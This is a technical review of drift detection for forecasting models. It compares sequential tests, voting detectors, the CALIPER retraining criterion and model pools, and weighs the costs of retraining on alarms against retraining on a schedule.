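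2. Multiply the gambler's wealth, which starts at 1, by $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$ for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, an unusually large error with $p=0.01$ multiplies the wealth by 5, and an ordinary one with $p=0.5$ multiplies it by 0.71.
3. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

If the errors are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely, the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

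According to *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), every detector that caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at $\alpha$ must become more conservative as time passes, and for some changes around step $t$ its expected delay is at least of the order of $\ln(t/\alpha)/D$. With $\alpha=5\%$ and a shift of one standard deviation, this expression rises from 20 steps at $t=1{,}000$ to 24 at $t=10{,}000$. The delay of Steland's test, which has the same kind of cap, grows more than fivefold between those two times, so most of its growth comes from the test's design rather than the cap.

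Controlling the average run length instead avoids this growth, but still allows frequent early false alarms. A detector that raises an alarm at step 1 half the time and at step 1,999 otherwise has an average run length of 1,000. Ramdas (2026) shows in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that a class of sequential tests called e-detectors limits early false alarms. If the operator sets the threshold at $b$, the average run length is at least $b$, and the chance of a false alarm by step $t$ is at most $t/b$. With $b=1{,}000$ and hourly data, the chance of a false alarm on the first day is at most 2.4%.

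Where the assumptions hold, the guarantees cost little. In *What Changed?*, a sequential test raised no false alarms and took 20% longer to detect drift. Its guarantee starts afresh after each alarm, so it doesn't cap the total number of false alarms over the years. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested three detectors on scores that an automated judge gave to language-model answers, using two data sets:

| Detector | False alarms on unchanged streams | Detected a subtle change |
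|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% and 67% | not comparable |
| Page-Hinkley, calibrated | 8% and 3% | 8% and 40% |
| Sequential test | at most 3% | 97% and 83% |

Forecast errors are a harder case because their order carries information. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used a conformal test martingale to monitor a program that corrected three frozen pretrained forecasters. On artificial exchangeable data, the test raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On five public forecasting data sets, it raised one in all 135 runs, where the guarantee would allow about seven. Some of those alarms may mark real changes, since nobody knows when these series drifted. E-detectors, used in place of the test, also raised alarms in all 135 runs.

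To separate the effect of overlapping forecasts from real drift, Han, Li and colleagues simulated noise without drift and scored a perfect forecaster on it. When each forecast had its own true values, the test raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs. When consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 true values, it raised one in 58 or 59 runs.

The false alarms also hurt accuracy, because each one made the correcting program adapt more aggressively. On the weather data, with realistically delayed labels, the program's final error was 1.4 to 2.4 times what it was without the monitor.

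An operator can remove the overlap by testing only every 96th score. On the real data, this reduced the runs with an alarm from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11. However, evidence then accumulates much more slowly. After the researchers introduced a lasting change, the test raised an alarm in 43 of 45 runs. The median delay was 405 steps with immediate labels and 501 steps (about three weeks of hourly data) with delayed labels.

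Some sequential tests tolerate dependence between observations. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) describes one that checks whether a 90% prediction interval contains the true value 90% of the time, given everything observed before. The test remains valid even if neighboring observations are closely related, so the operator can keep them all. But it detected the largest drift in only 9 of 20 runs. It also requires a forecaster whose intervals have the correct coverage at every step, given the past. If a load model's successive errors have a correlation of 0.7, a large error makes another more likely, so the test could raise a false alarm.

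### Voting in DriftGuard

Another way to reduce false alarms is to require several detectors to agree. Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa (2026), in *DriftGuard*, combined four detectors for retail sales forecasts:

- a comparison of recent forecast errors with those from a stable period;
- statistical tests on the inputs, including Kolmogorov-Smirnov and the stability index;
- an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal forecast errors and does badly on unusual ones;
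- a CUSUM on the forecast errors.

The system raises an alarm when at least three of its four detection methods indicate drift. Alam and colleagues tested it on the M5 data, 30,490 daily sales series from Walmart stores. It detected 97.8% of the drifts after an average of 4.2 days, with a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Comparing forecast errors alone detected 92% of the drifts and took 12 days.

Voting can improve on the individual detectors in this way only if they fail on different drifts. If each detector independently misses 8% of drifts, the vote fails 3.4% of the time, when at least two detectors miss the same drift. A vote is also only as fast as its third-fastest detector, so its average delay is shorter than the individual detectors' averages only when different detectors are slow on different drifts. In DriftGuard, three of the four detectors use the same forecast errors, so a run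 of unusual but harmless days could easily trigger all three and cause a false alarm.

Alam and colleagues created artificial drift by altering a random 20% of the products from day 1,800, for instance by cutting sales by a fifth or tripling their spread around the mean. Real drift is often slower and has no known starting date. Their forecaster was XGBoost, a decision-tree model, rather than a neural network. They equate the false-positive rate with about one unnecessary retraining a month. This is right for a single monitor with a daily check, but separate monitors on all 30,490 series would produce about 975 false alarms a day.

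DriftGuard's reported return of up to 417 times its computing cost depends on the researchers' cost assumptions. They convert forecast error into inventory cost with a simplified model, in which uncorrected drift raises the annual cost from \$10.2 million to \$14.3 million, and retraining brings it down to \$10.6 million for \$9,600 of computing. These figures give a return of about 384 times, not 417. Both returns are relative to leaving the drift uncorrected for a whole year.

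### Changes that adaptation hides

A detector may raise no alarm even when the data have changed. In Ba's simulation, with 1,000 samples in each window, a test at the 5% level detected a drift of 0.02 nats 69% of the time and a drift of 0.01 nats 28% of the time. Ba advises against interpreting the absence of an alarm unless the test would detect the smallest important change at least 80% of the time.

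When the forecaster keeps adapting, even a large change can escape a detector that monitors its errors. Suppose an aluminum smelter adds 200 megawatts to demand, and the forecaster adds a tenth of each error to its correction. The errors are then 200, 180, 162 megawatts and so on. A CUSUM detector with an allowance of 100 megawatts sums the amount by which each error exceeds 100, and its total peaks at 343 after seven errors. If the threshold is 400, it never raises an alarm, whereas with a frozen model it would raise one at the fifth error.

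*The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) measured how a classifier's own adaptation can hide changes from a detector that monitors its errors. On artificial financial series with 1,080 changes, a Page-Hinkley test detected 932 when it monitored the errors of an ordinary decision tree, but none when it monitored those of an adaptive random forest, which replaces outdated trees. In a separate experiment, ordinary updates to the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the error signal that disappeared, and the first replacement of a tree for only 0.7%.

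Larger changes can be harder to detect because the forest adapts to them faster. At one CUSUM threshold, the monitor detected none of the changes that raised the error rate by less than 11 percentage points, 92% of those that raised it by about 33 points, and only 4% of those that raised it by 50 points. A lower threshold detected more changes but also produced many false alarms on noisy data.

Han, Li and colleagues found the same effect in forecasting. An e-detector monitoring the frozen forecasters' errors raised an alarm within 960 steps of a lasting change in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without the change. When it monitored the adapted forecasts' errors, it raised no alarm in any of the 45 changed runs. On four of the five data sets, adaptation reduced the error after the change to between 16% and 73% of the frozen model's. The operator may still want the alarm, in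 case a faulty meter caused the change.

The simplest remedy is to monitor the errors of a frozen copy of the forecaster while the adapted version supplies the forecasts. This requires a second forecast at each step, and the operator has to replace the copy after each retraining, or the detector will keep raising alarms about old changes. Minato and colleagues also found that ADWIN, which compares parts of a window instead of adding up deviations, detected 1,063 of the 1,080 changes despite the adaptation. Those series had no errors before the change, which makes detection easier. On simulated streams with some errors from the start, KSWIN, another windowed detector, raised eight or nine false alarms per 1,000 steps.

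### Changes that average out

A detector that compares two sliding windows can miss a lasting change, because the windows differ only for a limited time. Suppose an operator compares the average error of the last 28 days with that of the 28 days before, and the mean rises by half a standard deviation. The expected difference peaks 28 days after the change, when one window lies entirely before it and the other entirely after. If the daily errors are independent, the difference is then $0.5/\sqrt{2/28}=1.9$ standard errors on average, and the chance of crossing a limit of three is about 13%. After 56 days both windows lie after the change, and the expected difference is back to zero. A CUSUM with a fixed reference would keep accumulating the deviations and would raise the alarm after about 31 days on average.

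A detector that compares neighboring windows may never notice slow drift. If rooftop panels lower noon load by 0.5 megawatts a day, the expected difference between the averages of two neighboring 28-day windows is always 14 megawatts. With a day-to-day standard deviation of 80 megawatts, that is only 0.65 standard errors, and it is no larger after a year, when noon load has fallen by more than 180 megawatts.

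Changes can also cancel out within a window. Suppose solar panels lower the load by 60 megawatts in five midday hours while electric cars raise it by 60 in five evening hours. The day's average load and average signed error stay the same, although ten hourly forecasts are wrong. Monitoring the absolute error solves this, because absolute errors do not cancel. The operator could also monitor each hour of the day separately to see when the errors occur, but 24 monitors that each average 1,000 days between false alarms will together produce one about every 42 days.

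Brief faults are hard to detect for the same reason. Minato and colleagues note that windowed tests lose power when a burst of errors is short compared with the window. A meter fault that adds 100 megawatts for six hours raises a one-week average by less than 4 megawatts. A shorter window would catch the fault, but its average is noisier, so the operator needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms and will miss more small, lasting changes.

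## Which data to retrain on, and when there is enough

After a real change, the operator can retrain on the drifting segment, which reflects current conditions but may cover only days, or on the non-drifting segment, which covers years but includes some patterns that no longer hold.

### Overfitting and forgetting

A linear forecaster shows how many new examples an engineer needs. Suppose it predicts the next hour's load from the last 360 hourly loads, and the unpredictable noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20 megawatts. If an engineer fits the 360 weights to $n$ independent examples with normally distributed inputs, the expected squared error exceeds the noise by

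$$\sigma^2\,\frac{360}{n-361}.$$

Estimating the weights from 26,000 examples adds 1.4% of the noise variance to the forecast's expected squared error, while estimating them from 500 adds 2.6 times the noise variance. With 360 examples or fewer, the model can overfit by reproducing every training value exactly, including the noise, and its forecasts on new data are poor.

The alternative is to keep the old model. Suppose rooftop panels make its forecasts wrong by 60 megawatts in five hours of every day. That adds an average of 750 to the squared error, or 1.9 times the noise variance. A model fitted only to new data becomes as accurate as the old one at about 553 examples. The first example that lies wholly after the change is complete after 361 hours, and the 553rd after 913 hours, or 38 days. The wait is longer because neighboring hours are similar, but penalizing large weights shortens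 it.

An engineer can also train the old weights further on the new data, which is called fine-tuning. This risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network learned earlier. If the new data cover only six summer weeks, the training loss won't penalize an update that ruins the winter forecasts. Continual learning, the study of networks that learn one thing after another, has concentrated on this problem. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, note that traditional continual learning methods prioritize retaining old knowledge. But after concept drift, part of that knowledge is wrong and the network should forget it. One way to compromise is to train on a mixture of new examples and noisy older ones, as D3A does.

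### CALIPER

An operator could find out whether there is enough new data by retraining every few days and testing the result, but this takes a lot of computation for a deep network. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, propose a test called CALIPER that uses only the data. After any detector raises an alarm, CALIPER determines how long to wait before retraining.

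The test looks for state dependence, which means that similar states lead to similar next states. If the readings since the alarm already show this regularity, a model should be able to learn from them. At each new reading, the program does the following:

1. It takes all readings since the alarm, called the post-drift window, and normalizes them. The latest transition, from state $x_q$ to the newest reading, serves as a test case. The earlier transitions serve as references.
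2. It measures the distance from $x_q$ to each reference state and divides it by the average distance, which gives $r_i$. Each reference receives the weight $w_i=e^{-\theta r_i}$. With $\theta=0$ all references count equally, and with a large $\theta$ only the closest ones count.
3. It computes the effective sample size at the largest $\theta$, which is 16:
$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$
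A hundred equal weights give 100, and one dominant weight gives about 1. If the result is below $3(d+1)$, where $d$ is the number of variables in the state, the program waits for more data.
4. For each $\theta$ in 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, it fits a weighted linear regression to the references, predicts the newest reading and adds the error to a running total for that $\theta$.
5. If the totals never rise from one $\theta$ to the next, it retrains the forecaster on the whole post-drift window. Otherwise it waits for the next reading.

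Suppose that after a change, a sensor reading $x$ is followed by $2x$ if $x$ is at most 0.5, and by $2(1-x)$ otherwise. The references are nine transitions that start from 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The test case starts at 0.15, so the next reading is 0.3.

| $\theta$ | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | 0.256 |
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.117 |
| 2 | 0.345 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.304 | 0.004 |
| 16 | 0.300 | below 0.001 |

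With $\theta=0$, the regression fits one straight line to both the rising and falling parts of the data, and predicts the average. As $\theta$ grows, the fit depends mostly on the references near 0.15, which lie on the rising part. The error falls at every step, so the last condition holds. But only two references lie close to 0.15, so the effective sample size is 2.0, below the required 6, and the program does not retrain yet. For one variable with evenly spread readings, the effective sample size is roughly a sixteenth of the number of references, so the program needs about 96 references.

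### How CALIPER performed

Fujiwara and colleagues used four data sets: human motion capture, a simulated chemical plant, sensors in cars and simulated chaotic systems. They paired two detectors, ADWIN and KSWIN, with three main kinds of model: kernel ridge regression (a classical nonlinear method), a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a basic neural network) and a Transformer. The models read 30 past values and predicted 1, 15 or 30 steps ahead. The team compared CALIPER with retraining after a fixed 128, 512 or 2,048 samples.

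Fujiwara and colleagues write that CALIPER "consistently matches or exceeds" the best fixed size. In their full results, averaged over the three horizons, it does so in 14 of the 24 combinations of data, model and detector. The last column gives each rule's MSE in its worst combination, relative to the best of the three fixed sizes in that combination.

| Rule | Lowest MSE | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
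| 128 samples | 2 of 24 | 66% higher |
| 512 samples | 7 of 24 | 230% higher |
| 2,048 samples | 1 of 24, and 2 ties | 49% higher |
| CALIPER | 12 of 24, and 2 ties | 16% higher |

The better argument for CALIPER is that it is less risky for an operator who has to choose how much data to retrain on before seeing the outcome. A fixed size of 512 was often the best choice on the chaotic systems, but it did very badly for the MLP on motion capture. Changing CALIPER's settings made little difference on three data sets, but on motion capture the error rose when the largest $\theta$ was 18 or more.

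Another experiment compared CALIPER with a model that takes a small training step at each new sample. On motion capture, with ADWIN as the detector, the MLP's MSE was 7.1 with CALIPER and 412.6 with online updates. On the chaotic systems it was 0.43 with CALIPER and 71.8 with online updates. Errors that large suggest the online training diverged. The Transformer was more stable, and on the car data its MSE was slightly lower with online updates (1.87) than with CALIPER (2.07). Kernel ridge regression also did better with online updates on the chemical plant, at 1.78 against 2.06. The online updates used plain gradient descent, so these results don't show how CALIPER would compare with PROCEED or another method designed for updating deployed models.

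### What the test can miss

CALIPER addresses sudden drift, after which the old model is of little use. Its theory assumes that the next state depends on the current one through a smooth function plus noise. Under this assumption, Fujiwara and colleagues prove that windows that clearly pass the test have stronger state dependence than windows that clearly fail it. They give only an informal argument that a network retrained on a passing window will forecast well. They also leave open how the guarantees extend to systems with hidden or outside influences, such as the weather for a model whose only input is load.

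The test can also give the wrong result for simple processes. If the next reading is a linear function of the current one plus noise, a regression on all references is the right model, and a tighter neighborhood only makes the estimate noisier. With an effective sample size of 6, the noise in the fit raises the typical error by at least 8%. The totals then tend to rise with $\theta$, however much data the program collects. The program may still retrain by luck, because it starts the totals as soon as the sample size is large enough, when each contains only one error.

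For the load forecaster, the choice of state matters most. If the state is the current load alone, the program may indicate after four days that there is enough data, but the forecaster's first training pair from the new regime is complete only after 16 days. Four days may also include no weekend, and the test checks only states that have already occurred. If the state is the whole look-back window, the required effective sample size is $3\times361=1{,}083$, which takes more than 45 days of hourly readings. If the state is the last 24 loads, the required size is 75. Fujiwara and colleagues suggest using a short history or a compressed representation in such cases.

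*When to retrain a machine learning model* addresses whether retraining is worthwhile by predicting how a model's performance will change, and tests this approach on seven classification data sets.

### Recovering the data before the alarm

CALIPER's window begins at the alarm, so it discards the readings between the change and the alarm, which already follow the new regime. The method in *Optimal Training of the Online Newton Algorithm based on Conformal CUSUM* (Grava and Vrins, 2026) recovers them. Like the conformal test martingale, its detector turns each forecast error into a bet that the errors have grown. At an alarm, the method finds the starting point from which the bets would have earned the most, takes it as the change point and refits the model on all readings since then.

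The simulation uses a linear relation with five inputs whose coefficients change once, halfway through 2,000 steps. The table gives the MSE after the change, averaged over 500 runs. The noise alone accounts for an MSE of 0.25.

| Method | MSE after the change |
|---|---|
| Never reset | 74.23 |
| Reset at each ADWIN alarm | 7.79 |
| Plain online gradient descent | 1.49 |
| Refit from the estimated change point | 1.20 |
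| Reset at the true change point | 0.62 |

Each forecast made with the old coefficients has an expected squared error of 148. Over 1,000 steps, the refitted model's total squared error is about 580 higher than that of a model reset at the true time of the change, a difference equal to only four such forecasts. But its margin over gradient descent is modest, and the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of looking back, because the ADWIN version differed in both its detector and its restart. Fitting five coefficients also takes only a handful of readings. A network that needs weeks of data would gain less from recovering a few days before the alarm.

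### Retraining on segments

PELT finds all the change points in a stored series at once, so the last one marks the start of the latest segment without a separate alarm. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* tests this on 26,287 hourly readings of electricity use in a California office building, from 2018 to 2020, and on an artificial interest-rate series. It compares an MLP trained on the full training period with one trained only on the data after the last change point. The second MLP's MAE was 27% lower on the building data (0.178 against 0.244) and 44% lower on the artificial series. The paper's abstract gives the 44% as the building result.

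A linear model improved even more on the building data, by 68%, but it also received additional input features when it was retrained, so the change of data explains only part of the gain. Both tests used a single train-test split. Neither included a model trained on an arbitrary recent period, such as the last six months, so they don't show that PELT's cut was better than an arbitrary one.

Discarding everything before a cut also wastes older data that still apply, as in the district where panels changed only clear middays. LEAF keeps part of the old training set and over-samples the regions with the largest errors. *A Scalable Approach to Covariate and Concept Drift Management* (Yarabolu, Waghmare and colleagues, 2024) instead selects whole segments, using scores from an earlier method called Quilt. For each old segment, the method computes the average gradient of the loss, which describes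 how training on that segment would change the model. It computes the same gradient for held-out data from the current segment, and keeps the old segment if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and the distance between them is below a threshold.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the current data give an average gradient of $(-4, 2)$. The program takes the product of the two gradients, which must be positive, and their distance, which here must be below 5:

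| Old segment | Gradient | Product | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last spring | $(-3, 2)$ | 16 | 1.0 | Keep |
| Lockdown | $(5, -1)$ | −22 | 9.5 | Drop |
| Faulty meter | $(-12, 9)$ | 66 | 10.6 | Drop |

The product alone would have kept the faulty weeks, because training on them moves the weights in the right direction but much too far. From the remaining segments, a random forest picks the batches whose inputs most resemble the data the model will face.

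The experiments measured the accuracy of classifiers on 12 data sets. Training on the latest segment alone beat training on all data on eight of them, and selection beat both on 11. Four examples show the range:

| Data | All data | Latest segment | Selected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine (artificial) | 44.9% | 89.9% | 95.5% |
| Random RBF (artificial) | 82.1% | 67.9% | 83.9% |
| Australian electricity market | 69.4% | 70.9% | 83.3% |
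| Weather | 80.0% | 75.6% | 77.8% |

On the Sine data, the old and new rules conflict so strongly that a model trained on all the data does worse than random guessing. On the weather data, the old records remained useful and selection dropped too many of them. Most of the advantage comes from the choice of segments; on the electricity data, Quilt alone reached 83.1%. An engineer could compute the same scores for a forecaster from the gradient of its squared error, but Yarabolu and colleagues did not test forecasting.

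### A pool of models for regimes that return

When an old regime returns, a model trained only on recent data has to learn it again. One remedy is to keep a separate model for each regime, but this requires identifying which regime is present. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (2026) identifies the regime for classifiers by comparing a summary of recent data with stored summaries of earlier regimes. The summaries don't have to describe the regimes fully, as long as they distinguish them.

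*Continuous Evolution Pool* (CEP; Zhan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to forecasting. It keeps a pool of forecasters, each with a stored mean and standard deviation. For each forecast, CEP computes the mean and standard deviation of the latest readings and uses the forecaster whose stored values are nearest. If the new mean differs from the stored one by more than three stored standard deviations, CEP copies that forecaster and trains the copy on the new regime. It trains only the forecaster in use, so the others keep what they have learned, and it skips training when the true values appear to belong to another regime. CEP deletes any forecaster that has been idle for more steps than 1.5 times the number of forecasts it has made.

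With default settings, the program can delete a seasonal forecaster before its season returns. A winter forecaster that makes 120 daily forecasts is deleted after 180 idle days, but the next winter is 245 days away. Zhan and colleagues advise a higher limit for yearly patterns. The signature also misses changes that barely move the mean. Rooftop panels that remove 60 megawatts for five hours a day lower the daily average by only 12.5 megawatts, so the program would create a new forecaster only if the stored standard deviation were about 4 megawatts or less.

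Adding the pool to seven networks on eight data sets, with delayed labels and horizons of 30 and 60 steps, lowered the MSE in 47 of 56 cases. The reduction averaged 3.5% over all 56 cases, with 8.2% for the temporal convolutional network and 2.7% for the other six. The pool made no difference on the traffic data. FSNet, which stores old patterns inside a single network, did worse than the plain convolutional network on all eight data sets.

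These gains probably do not come from returning seasons. The weather data cover four years, so every season returns, yet the pool changed the MSE by only −0.35% to +1.44%. One of the largest gains was on ETTm1, whose 14,400 quarter-hourly readings cover only 150 days. The look-back window was 60 steps, or 15 hours, so the mean of a window depends on the time of day. The pool may mostly have separated day from night, which a forecaster with calendar inputs or a longer window can do without the pool.

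*Adaptive Fine-Tuning via Pattern Specialization for Deep Time Series Forecasting* builds its pool before deployment. Saadallah and Al-Ademi train a base network, sort more recent windows into clusters by shape, and fine-tune one copy of the network on each cluster. In service, the program uses the copy whose cluster center is nearest to the current window. When windows drift away from all the centers, it forms new clusters and adds copies for those that are sufficiently different. The table gives the average scaled error on 113 series for three of the networks:

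| Network | Base | Specialized copies | Copies added on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.166 | 0.135 | 0.120 |
| DeepAR | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.129 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.115 | 0.088 | 0.083 |

For the convolutional network and the Temporal Fusion Transformer, most of the improvement came from the copies made before deployment. Besides being specialized, those copies had the advantage of training on later data that was not used to train the base network. Fine-tuning a single copy on all of that data would have separated the two effects.

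### Tuning part of the network

Freezing most of a network reduces the new data needed to retrain it. Suppose the frozen layers of the load forecaster turn the look-back window into 64 features, and the engineer refits only the final linear layer. By the formula for the linear forecaster, with 64 weights in place of 360, the refitted layer becomes more accurate than the outdated model after about 100 examples instead of 553. Enough examples are available 19 days after the change instead of 38. Correcting the forecasts by a constant takes even less data, because the constant can be estimated from a few forecast errors.

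The saving from tuning only the final layer depends on whether the frozen features still contain what the new regime requires. If they hold almost no information about cloud cover, for instance, no final layer can recover it. In earlier tests of this approach, D3A lost little accuracy, but SOLID rarely beat a frozen model. The SOLID tests used ordinary benchmark series, so they don't show how well partial tuning works in the weeks after a sudden change.

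### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

After a sudden change, the evidence favors training on data from the new regime, starting at the estimated change point. If the state has few variables, CALIPER is a reasonable way to decide how long to wait before retraining. Until then, the operator can correct the forecasts by an offset or refit the final layer. A false alarm does the most harm with this approach, because the operator discards years of valid data. The operator can guard against this by keeping the old model and switching only if the new one does better on recent data that neither has trained on.

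Gradual and incremental drift have no single starting date, so the operator has to choose how far back to go. Suppose panels lower noon load by 0.5 megawatts a day, and an engineer estimates the current correction from the average of the last $n$ daily errors, whose noise has a standard deviation of 20 megawatts. The average lags by about $n/4$ megawatts and its noise variance is $400/n$, so the expected squared error is

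$$\frac{n^2}{16}+\frac{400}{n}.$$

The best window is about 15 days, and it would be about four days if the change were eight times as fast. Selecting similar segments also helped on Hyperplane, an artificial data set whose rule shifts over time. Accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 89.3% for the latest segment alone. A pool of models made almost no difference in the gradual-drift test by Zhan and colleagues, but they forecast only one step ahead.

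For recurring drift, the simplest choice is to keep whole years in the training set and give the network calendar and weather data, so that the inputs explain the seasonal variation. A pool makes more sense for regimes that the inputs can't identify, such as a factory that alternates between two production schedules. The experiments with CEP used public series with no record of when a regime began or returned, so they can't show whether CEP recognized regimes correctly.

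## Retraining on an alarm compared with retraining on a schedule

An operator can also retrain on a schedule, for instance on the first day of every month. A schedule needs no threshold and can't raise a false alarm, but it sometimes retrains when nothing has changed and sometimes leaves an outdated model in service for weeks. A detector is worth having only if it does better than a well-chosen schedule. DriftGuard calculates its return by comparison with never retraining, which doesn't show whether its detector would do better than a schedule.

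### The cost of each policy

Let $C$ be the cost of one retraining, including the computing and the work of checking the new model before release. Suppose the data change suddenly $m$ times a year, and each change costs $s$ a month in worse forecasts until a retrained model takes over. Retraining helps only once $d$ months of new data exist. If the detector finds every change within those $d$ months and also raises $F$ false alarms a year, retraining on alarms costs

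$$(m+F)\,C+m\,s\,d$$

a year. An operator who retrains every $T$ months pays for $12/T$ retrainings. Once there is enough new data, the next scheduled retraining is on average another $T/2$ months away, so the schedule costs

$$\frac{12}{T}\,C+m\,s\left(d+\frac T2\right).$$

This is lowest when $T=\sqrt{24C/(ms)}$.

Suppose retraining costs \$6,000, mostly in staff time, and needs half a month of new data. The data changes four times a year, and an outdated model costs \$4,000 a month. The best schedule is then to retrain every three months.

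| Policy | Retraining | Outdated model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms, none of them false | \$24,000 | \$8,000 | \$32,000 |
| Alarms, 4 false a year | \$48,000 | \$8,000 | \$56,000 |
| Alarms, 9 false a year | \$78,000 | \$8,000 | \$86,000 |
| Schedule, every 3 months | \$24,000 | \$32,000 | \$56,000 |
| Schedule, every month | \$72,000 | \$16,000 | \$88,000 |

Retraining on alarms and retraining quarterly break even at four false alarms a year. On hourly data, a detector with an average run length of 1,000 steps raises about nine false alarms a year, so the quarterly schedule costs much less. The same detector looks slightly better than a monthly schedule, because monthly retraining is too frequent at these costs. An experiment that compares a detector with a single arbitrary schedule can therefore favor the detector even when a better schedule would outperform it.

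Retraining on a schedule also has an advantage when the alarm misses a change, because it limits how long the model can stay outdated. In the example, a change that goes unnoticed for six months costs \$24,000, as much as four false alarms.

A detector is worth less when retraining is cheap. If a script releases each model without a human check and each retraining costs \$60, the best schedule is to retrain every nine days and costs \$12,800 a year. A perfect detector would save only about \$4,600 of that, compared with \$24,000 in the first case.

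The formulas assume sudden changes. Under steady drift, such as the growth of rooftop solar, no retraining date is much better than another, so an alarm offers little advantage in timing.

### Checking a model before release

Computing is often the smaller part of $C$. *When to retrain a machine learning model* also counts the work of collecting and cleaning data, the work of experts who deploy and maintain the model, and the higher risk that comes with any new model.

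At the bank ING, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues chose not to retrain as soon as the detector fired, because a data scientist has to check the new model before it goes into service and may not be at work when the alarm comes. They instead looked for alarms at the end of each week, so detecting a change on Tuesday rather than Thursday would not lead to earlier retraining. ING retrains monthly partly because large organizations require a lot of validation before redeploying a model. The engineers also have so little time for retraining that they try only a few settings for each model, and they could search more thoroughly if they retrained less often.

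### Rules that weigh the costs

A drift detector's threshold doesn't depend on the price of retraining. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, designed a rule called CARA that does take it into account. CARA estimates how much an outdated model harms the predictions that users are currently asking for. For a request $q$, recent data $D$ and a model $M$, the staleness cost is

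$$\psi(q,D,M)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathrm{sim}(q,x)\,\ell(M,x,y),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss on a past example and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar that example is to the request. CARA subtracts the same quantity computed on the data that the model trained on, and retrains when the total over all current requests exceeds a threshold. It chooses the threshold by replaying historical data and finding the value with the lowest combined cost of staleness and retraining.

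Suppose the loss was 1 for both cold and mild hours in the training data, and that half of the recent examples are cold hours with a loss of 4 and half are mild hours with a loss of 1. For a request about a mild hour, only the mild examples count toward the average loss over all examples, which is 0.5 on both data sets and so has not changed. For a cold hour, the average has risen by 1.5, from 0.5 to 2. An operator who needs forecasts for May can therefore put off retraining, even though an ordinary detector would have raised an alarm about the errors on cold days.

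*When to retrain a machine learning model*, whose rule relies on predicted performance instead, also gives an upper limit on the number of worthwhile retrainings. Let $\alpha$ be the cost of one retraining, measured in units of the model's loss over one period, and let $L$ be the most that training one period later can change a model's loss. Over $T$ periods, the cheapest policy retrains at most

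$$T-\sqrt{\alpha/L}$$

times. If $T$ is 12 months and $\alpha$ is $100L$, the limit is two. The limit is loose, however. A single retraining in month $k$ can lower the loss by at most $kL$ in each of the remaining $13-k$ months, which adds up to no more than $42L$. That is less than the cost of $100L$, so the operator should not retrain at all.

### How often global models need retraining

Many companies train one global model on thousands of series. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten such models, five of them neural networks, on 28,298 daily sales series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly sales series from online sellers. He compared ten retraining schedules over a test year, from weekly retraining to none. For nearly all the models, the schedule hardly affected the accuracy of point forecasts, and the loss of accuracy was below 5% even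 without retraining. On the weekly data, some models became more accurate when he retrained them less often.

Forecasts of a range of outcomes were more sensitive to the time between retrainings. On the Walmart data, their quality fell steadily as that time grew, by up to 5% or 6%. Zanotti found no statistically significant loss as long as he retrained at least every month or two. This sensitivity matters to a load operator who uses the forecast range to decide how much reserve capacity to hold.

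Zanotti attributes the stable accuracy to stable demand. In the cost formulas, the cost of using an outdated model was almost zero, so neither a schedule nor a detector could reduce it much. The results show that frequent retraining can be wasteful, but they don't show how a global model would perform during a lockdown.

For a retailer of Walmart's size, with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores, Zanotti estimates an average computing cost of about \$750,000 for weekly retraining on daily data and \$250,000 for a single training run. Retraining monthly instead of weekly saved almost 75% of computing time for models such as boosted trees, but sometimes less than 30% for neural networks. The difference is probably because the measured time includes making forecasts, which a network has to do however rarely it retrains.

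Retraining also causes problems for people who use the forecasts. A planner who has already ordered stock, for example, may have to revise the order when a newly trained model gives a different forecast. In a follow-up study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) measured how much the forecast for a given date changes from one forecasting day to the next. Most global models gave steadier point forecasts when he retrained them less often. Longer retraining intervals also steadied the forecasts from exponential smoothing, a classical method that fits a separate model to each series, but made them consistently less accurate.

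### Alarms and monthly retraining at ING

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues compared the two policies on 16 series, which recorded the processor and memory use of eight machines over about nine months in 2023. Each series had its own model, which made a two-week forecast every week. They retrained one version of each model every month and the other at the end of any week in which FEDD, the detector that tracks features of the series, raised an alarm.

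Retraining on an alarm instead of monthly cut the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. On eight of the 16 series, the forecasts were as good as with monthly retraining or up to 6.7% better. The error was 19.2% higher on the memory series of one server, Machine 3, and 5.7% higher on its processor series. The average error across all 16 series was 0.8% higher, but it was 0.4% lower without the worst series.

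Machine 3 went through short, sudden changes, which FEDD handled badly, probably because of its cooldown. FEDD raised no alarm during the eight weeks it spent collecting a new reference window, although the data changed considerably in that time. The first retraining also came too early to help, because the training data contained little of the new pattern. The researchers suggest retraining on a schedule for series like this one and on alarms for the others.

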